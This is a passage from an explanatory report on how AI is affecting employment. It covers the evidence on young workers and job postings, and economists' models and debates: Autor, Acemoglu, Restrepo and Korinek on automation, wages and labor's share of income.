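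Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still rose by about 4 percent. The gap among young workers came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers.

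Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for events at individual firms. By the current measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened by 4 percentage points. Comparing the headline figures would overstate the increase as 6 points.

Critics question whether AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings also fell more in exposed occupations than in others, but that this trend started in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. The divergence also shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

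They reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also find that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall is not just the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Still, they present their results as early descriptive signs, not an estimate of what AI caused.

Evidence on unemployment is mixed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop still counts as employed.

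Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) compared occupations instead and found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in those exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, which fits the Stanford finding about hiring, but they were not losing jobs faster.

### Companies exposed to AI agents

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used share prices to estimate each company's exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. They measured the weekly growth of agent use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models, and checked whether each company's shares did better or worse than market movements would predict in weeks when agent use grew quickly. Companies whose shares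 did better counted as more exposed.

The researchers matched these estimates to 34.8 million US job postings by 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026. When a company's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies), its postings grew 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over nine months.

They also compared job postings before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, on September 29, 2025. Exposure measured just before the release was not significantly related to earlier growth in postings. Over the following six months, postings grew 4.73 percent less for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was 4.54 percent for non-senior jobs and not statistically significant for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

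The 4.73 percent figure is a gap in job postings between companies, so it doesn't show that agents eliminated that share of jobs. Postings could rise at every company and still show the same gap, and not every posting leads to a hire. Share prices are also an indirect guide to which companies use agents, although the study found that more exposed companies were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, by 1.39 percentage points against an average of 5.5 percent. Something else could still affect both a company's share price and its hiring plans.

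They also found, as the Stanford study did, that junior workers are the most affected. But ratings of occupations' exposure to AI, including the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used, did little to predict changes in companies' job postings.

### Reading the lack of an aggregate effect

Stable employment totals are strong evidence that AI has not already caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because someone who thinks workers will always find new jobs and someone who thinks AI will replace workers after a slow start both predict stable totals in the early years.

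National totals can also hide large losses in a small group. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers. A 19 percent shortfall in their employment then lowers the total by about 0.6 percent. At the ADP sample's usual growth rate, total employment would make up that loss in four months.

Slower hiring is harder to see than layoffs because nobody loses a job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their 2005–2019 growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment still rose. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the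 shortfall.

Much of the data also comes from a period when companies made little use of agents. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 8.5 percent of the text that models processed in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later. The service handles only about 2 percent of worldwide AI use, so the shift elsewhere may have been slower. But employment figures that end in mid-2026 can include only the first months of any effect agents have had on jobs.

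Better data would help distinguish these possibilities. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, finds that US government surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not link the answers to what happens to the firms' workers. Beech concludes that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market.

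## Where do these economists say AI could differ from earlier technologies?

Autor's O-ring argument and Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect both depend on there being tasks that people do better than machines. For most of the computer age, economists could say roughly which tasks those were, because programmers could automate only work they could describe step by step. AI has removed much of that limit, and the economists who explained why jobs survived earlier machines disagree about how much of their explanation applies to AI.

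### Polanyi's paradox

Autor used an idea he called Polanyi's paradox to explain why computers took over bookkeeping but not housecleaning. The name comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966, "We know more than we can tell." For example, people can ride a bicycle or recognize a friend without being able to state the rules they follow.

In 2015, Autor saw two ways engineers could get around the paradox. They could simplify the machine's surroundings, as car factories do so that robots can install windshields. Repair shops still used technicians to replace broken windshields because that job takes more adaptability. Engineers could also use machine learning, in which software infers rules from examples. A programmer who defines a chair by its legs, arms and back will leave out stools, and a looser definition will let in small tables. A learning system instead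 finds statistical patterns in a large set of labeled pictures.

Autor judged the results inconsistent and "typically only so-so". IBM's Watson computer beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. He called such systems prototypes and noted that researchers disagreed about how far they would improve. He did not expect machines to take over the vast majority of tasks soon, and he thought the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense were immense.

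Much of that forecast is now out of date. His examples of tasks that people could do but not explain included writing a persuasive paragraph, identifying a bird from a glimpse and developing a hypothesis about something poorly understood. AI systems now do all of these. He also pointed out that Google's self-driving car needed a person to take over at an unexpected detour. Driverless taxis now carry passengers. His forecast has held up better for physical work, where people still do most repairs, cleaning and personal care.

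The O-ring argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on which tasks are left to people. But economists no longer have their best rule for predicting which tasks those will be.

### Two futures for human expertise

In their later essay, Autor and Thompson reject two common explanations of why AI is different. The first is that AI does things only humans could do before, but so did machines that sewed clothes. The second is that earlier machines moved predictably from less skilled to more skilled work, giving workers time to stay ahead, but factories eliminated the skilled trade of handloom weaving and left people with simpler work.

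They also think AI differs "profoundly" because it learns from examples instead of following rules people have stated. A traditional diagnostic program built around ten variables can never discover that an eleventh matters, but a machine learning system can. In their view, AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox and even reversed it, since computers have now learned things they usually cannot explain to people.

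Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and describe two scenarios.

In the more hopeful scenario, AI creates demand for expertise that nobody can yet imagine. Few people in 1900 could have foreseen an economy with millions of software engineers and health technicians. New jobs might involve guiding AI systems or applying their results to particular cases. Society's main problem would be moving workers from old jobs to new ones.

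In the other scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and human labor loses its market value. Some things, such as beachfront property, would still be scarce, but most people could not afford them because they would have nothing to sell. Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of the value produced in industrialized economies. Without that income, people would depend on whoever owned the machines, and Autor and Thompson doubt that the owners would be generous.

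They also fear for democracy. Voters can make claims on a country's wealth partly because other people see them as contributing to it, and a democracy might not last if most citizens seemed only to make claims. A sharp fall in labor's share of income over the next decade or two could cause a political crisis even while most people still had jobs.

Autor had written in 2015 that if machines made labor superfluous, distribution would become the main economic problem. But he ended that essay by siding with the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1966 had dismissed worries about "intolerable abundance" and thought scarcity was the real problem. Autor and Thompson use Simon's phrase to describe a future that they say governments should prepare for.

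In 2015 Autor discussed models in which robots enrich one generation and impoverish later ones, and noted that a suitable tax on capital would fix this. But governments may be less willing to collect such a tax if the loss of work also weakens democracy. Autor and Thompson therefore propose giving everyone a substantial share of productive assets from birth, so that people's income would depend less on continuing political support. Spreading ownership widely this way would take decades, so they want governments to start experimenting now.

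### A hard transition, even with enough jobs

Autor is more worried about pay than about the number of jobs. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, from Issues in Science and Technology, he says the United States is running out of workers, not jobs. A translator who loses work to AI can probably find another job, but it is unlikely to pay as well, because the expertise employers were paying for has lost its value.

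One of Autor's main concerns about AI is how quickly it could change work. New jobs seldom go to the people who lost the old ones, partly because it takes so long to gain new expertise. Few people move from production work to graphic art, or from food service to law, mid-career. A translator's children may study data science instead, but that does little to help the translator. When change is gradual, older workers can retire while younger ones choose other fields.

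AI may also make it harder to become an expert. Autor and Thompson expect senior programmers to gain from tools that write routine code, which leave them more time for design. For junior programmers, writing that code was the most expert part of the job, so their wages may fall. Firms will still need experienced programmers, and new programmers will need a way to gain that experience. Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships and simulators could replace some of the lost entry-level work.

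Autor's recent example of rapid change is the growth of Chinese imports. More than a million US manufacturing jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2007. This was a small loss for the whole economy, but it was concentrated in relatively few counties, mostly in the South, that made goods such as textiles and furniture. Many of the workers had spent years learning skills that no other local employer needed. The jobs open to them, such as cleaning or security, paid less because almost anyone could do them.

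Autor expects AI to resemble the China shock mainly in its speed, and sees three differences:

- AI's effects will probably be less concentrated geographically. The United States has lost millions of clerical jobs over several decades without any one region being devastated, because every region had offices.
- AI will mostly affect particular occupations and tasks, whereas imports threatened entire industries.
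- For most manufacturers, Chinese competition brought only losses, but many firms will find that AI makes them more productive. They may still lay off workers.

These differences should make the losses easier for communities to bear, but if AI affects many occupations at once, displaced workers will have fewer places to go. A factory worker displaced by imports could look for work in services, which Chinese goods did not compete with. The economist Alex Imas makes the related point in Oman Observer that employers have time to create new roles when change is slow, but may not when it is fast.

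Autor favors wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. Someone who went from a $25-an-hour job to a $15 one would receive another $5 an hour for a limited time. In a US program for people who lost jobs to trade, eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner than similar workers and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. But it worked by getting people into jobs faster, so it would help much less if AI left too few jobs.

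### Acemoglu's concern about the direction of AI

Acemoglu does not expect AI to take over most work soon. In April he rejected predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years, according to Hemmadi (2026). Two months later, he scorned the idea that AI might automate every job, Fortune (2026) reports. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the comedian Jon Stewart that he does expect AI to disrupt white-collar work, but that the timing is unclear.

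Acemoglu's main concern is which kinds of AI companies choose to build. Digital technology increased inequality over the past four decades, and in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026), he argues that AI can avoid repeating this only if developers turn away from excessive automation. This follows from his work with Restrepo, in which workers did well when new tasks kept up with automation and badly when new tasks fell behind.

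Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five kinds of technological change they distinguish, only the creation of new tasks clearly meets this standard. Automation does not, and neither do tools that let less expert people do expert work, because such tools can make existing expertise less valuable.

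Two of the three imaginary tools they describe for aircraft maintenance illustrate the choice. An "automator" uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through a repair, until robots can replace that person too. An "assistant" suggests tests to a trained technician, checks regulations and creates practice cases. Either tool could get an aircraft back into service, but the automator makes a technician's training unnecessary, while the assistant makes it more useful.

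Acemoglu and his coauthors think companies build too few AI tools that assist workers. Leading firms expect to earn more from automation than from such tools, and many AI researchers see a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their field's highest goal. The policies they suggest include changing the tax code, enforcing competition law and protecting workers' rights to their own expertise.

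They also give a technical reason to favor collaboration. A tool that replaces an expert must be nearly flawless, but one that advises an expert can be useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes. This argument is good while AI is unreliable but weakens as AI improves. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess, in which teams of people and computers briefly beat computers alone, until the computers improved and human help was no longer useful. They think the same may be happening in customer service.

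The economist Joshua Gans shares the wish for technology that makes incomes more equal, but he has a more basic objection, that the paper leaves it unclear what pro-worker AI is. The term is hard to define. If AI lets nurse practitioners diagnose conditions that only doctors could diagnose before, nurses' pay may rise and doctors' pay may fall. Patients would probably benefit, but whether the tool is "pro-worker" depends on whether one considers the nurses or the doctors.

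### Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy

Acemoglu's proposals assume that people will still have an advantage in some new tasks. Restrepo, his coauthor on the task model, has studied what happens if they don't. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do any valuable work, including physical work through machines, if they have enough computing power, or compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is now at Yale and advises the AI company Anthropic on economics.

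He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. In the model, computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

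Firms would eventually use computers even for the work computers are relatively worst at, though the principle of comparative advantage suggests leaving that work to people, because the human workforce is limited and compute keeps growing. If people made all the deliveries, for example, a shortage of deliveries would eventually hold back the whole economy, so firms would use computers for deliveries too.

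People can still earn a living in this economy, because hiring them saves compute that has other uses. For someone whose work computers also do:

wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

If an hour of a person's work would take 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere, that person earns $30 an hour. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than the value of the compute it would take, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

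Once computers do all the bottleneck work, more compute raises output but no longer raises wages. Suppose that it would take 100 units of compute to replace all workers, and that each unit produces $1 of output:

| Compute available | Total output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

The labor share approaches zero even though workers earn as much as before. Nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

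Restrepo's assumptions remove the reinstatement effect, though he does not discuss it. In his earlier model with Acemoglu, new tasks raise demand for labor because people have the advantage in them. If computers can also do the new tasks, new work can't push wages above the cost of replacing people with compute or stop the fall in the labor share.

The outlook for wages themselves is better in the model. Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without such AI. His argument supposes that a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If that output were worth more than their work in the AI economy, competitive markets would already have arranged the move, so their work in the AI economy must be worth at least as much. The argument covers total wages, and some workers could still lose a great deal.

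How wages change on the way to full automation also depends on what limits its pace. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new AI abilities, wages can drop suddenly once computers can do the last task that needed a particular skill.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could therefore be better off under full automation than in a world without computers, but still worse off than they are now. His argument also assumes that employers pay workers what their work adds to output, which may not hold if the owners of AI gain overwhelming political power. And if production needs other scarce inputs,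 such as rare minerals, people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem of scarce inputs but thinks AI would also help expand their supply.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that full automation would come quickly, because a computer may be able to do a task long before it can do so cheaply. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate dates from 2024 and covers only visual tasks, so it is weak evidence about today's AI agents.

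### Korinek's objection and the replies

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia takes seriously the possibility that AI will become better than people at every task. If that happens, the historical record will be a poor guide to what comes next, because past machines that took over old work could not also learn the new work. Korinek told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by Oman Observer, that the US safety net was designed for "transitory shocks" and that the shock from AI might be more permanent. He was about to take leave from his university to join Anthropic.

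Some economists reply that AI may spread slowly. Gimbel points out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. Acemoglu does not expect widespread automation in the next few years. Erik Brynjolfsson, a coauthor of the Stanford payroll study, agrees that new technologies have sometimes taken decades to raise productivity, but doesn't think AI will take that long. Even a long delay wouldn't resolve Korinek's concern if AI eventually learns to do all the new work too.

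Some economists also reply that people will keep an advantage in some work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which spectators value because people are competing. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in most services, and asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child. Even if customers insist on people for some services, those jobs must be numerous and well paid to support most workers. Autor replies that people have always failed to imagine future jobs. That is a good reason not to assume today's list of tasks is complete, but it doesn't show that people will be better than AI at new ones.

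The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, reduces the debate to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. It puts Korinek among "the alarmed" and Acemoglu among "the patient".

A survey published in spring 2026 suggests that economists' forecasts depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and other researchers asked economists about the next five and 25 years. According to Oman Observer, most expected economic growth to speed up slightly but stay close to historical patterns. When they considered rapid AI progress, they forecast much faster growth, greater inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. People in the AI industry gave broadly similar answers.

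The economists thought rapid progress was unlikely but plausible. AI has advanced quickly since they answered, so their forecasts for that case deserve more attention now than they did in the spring.
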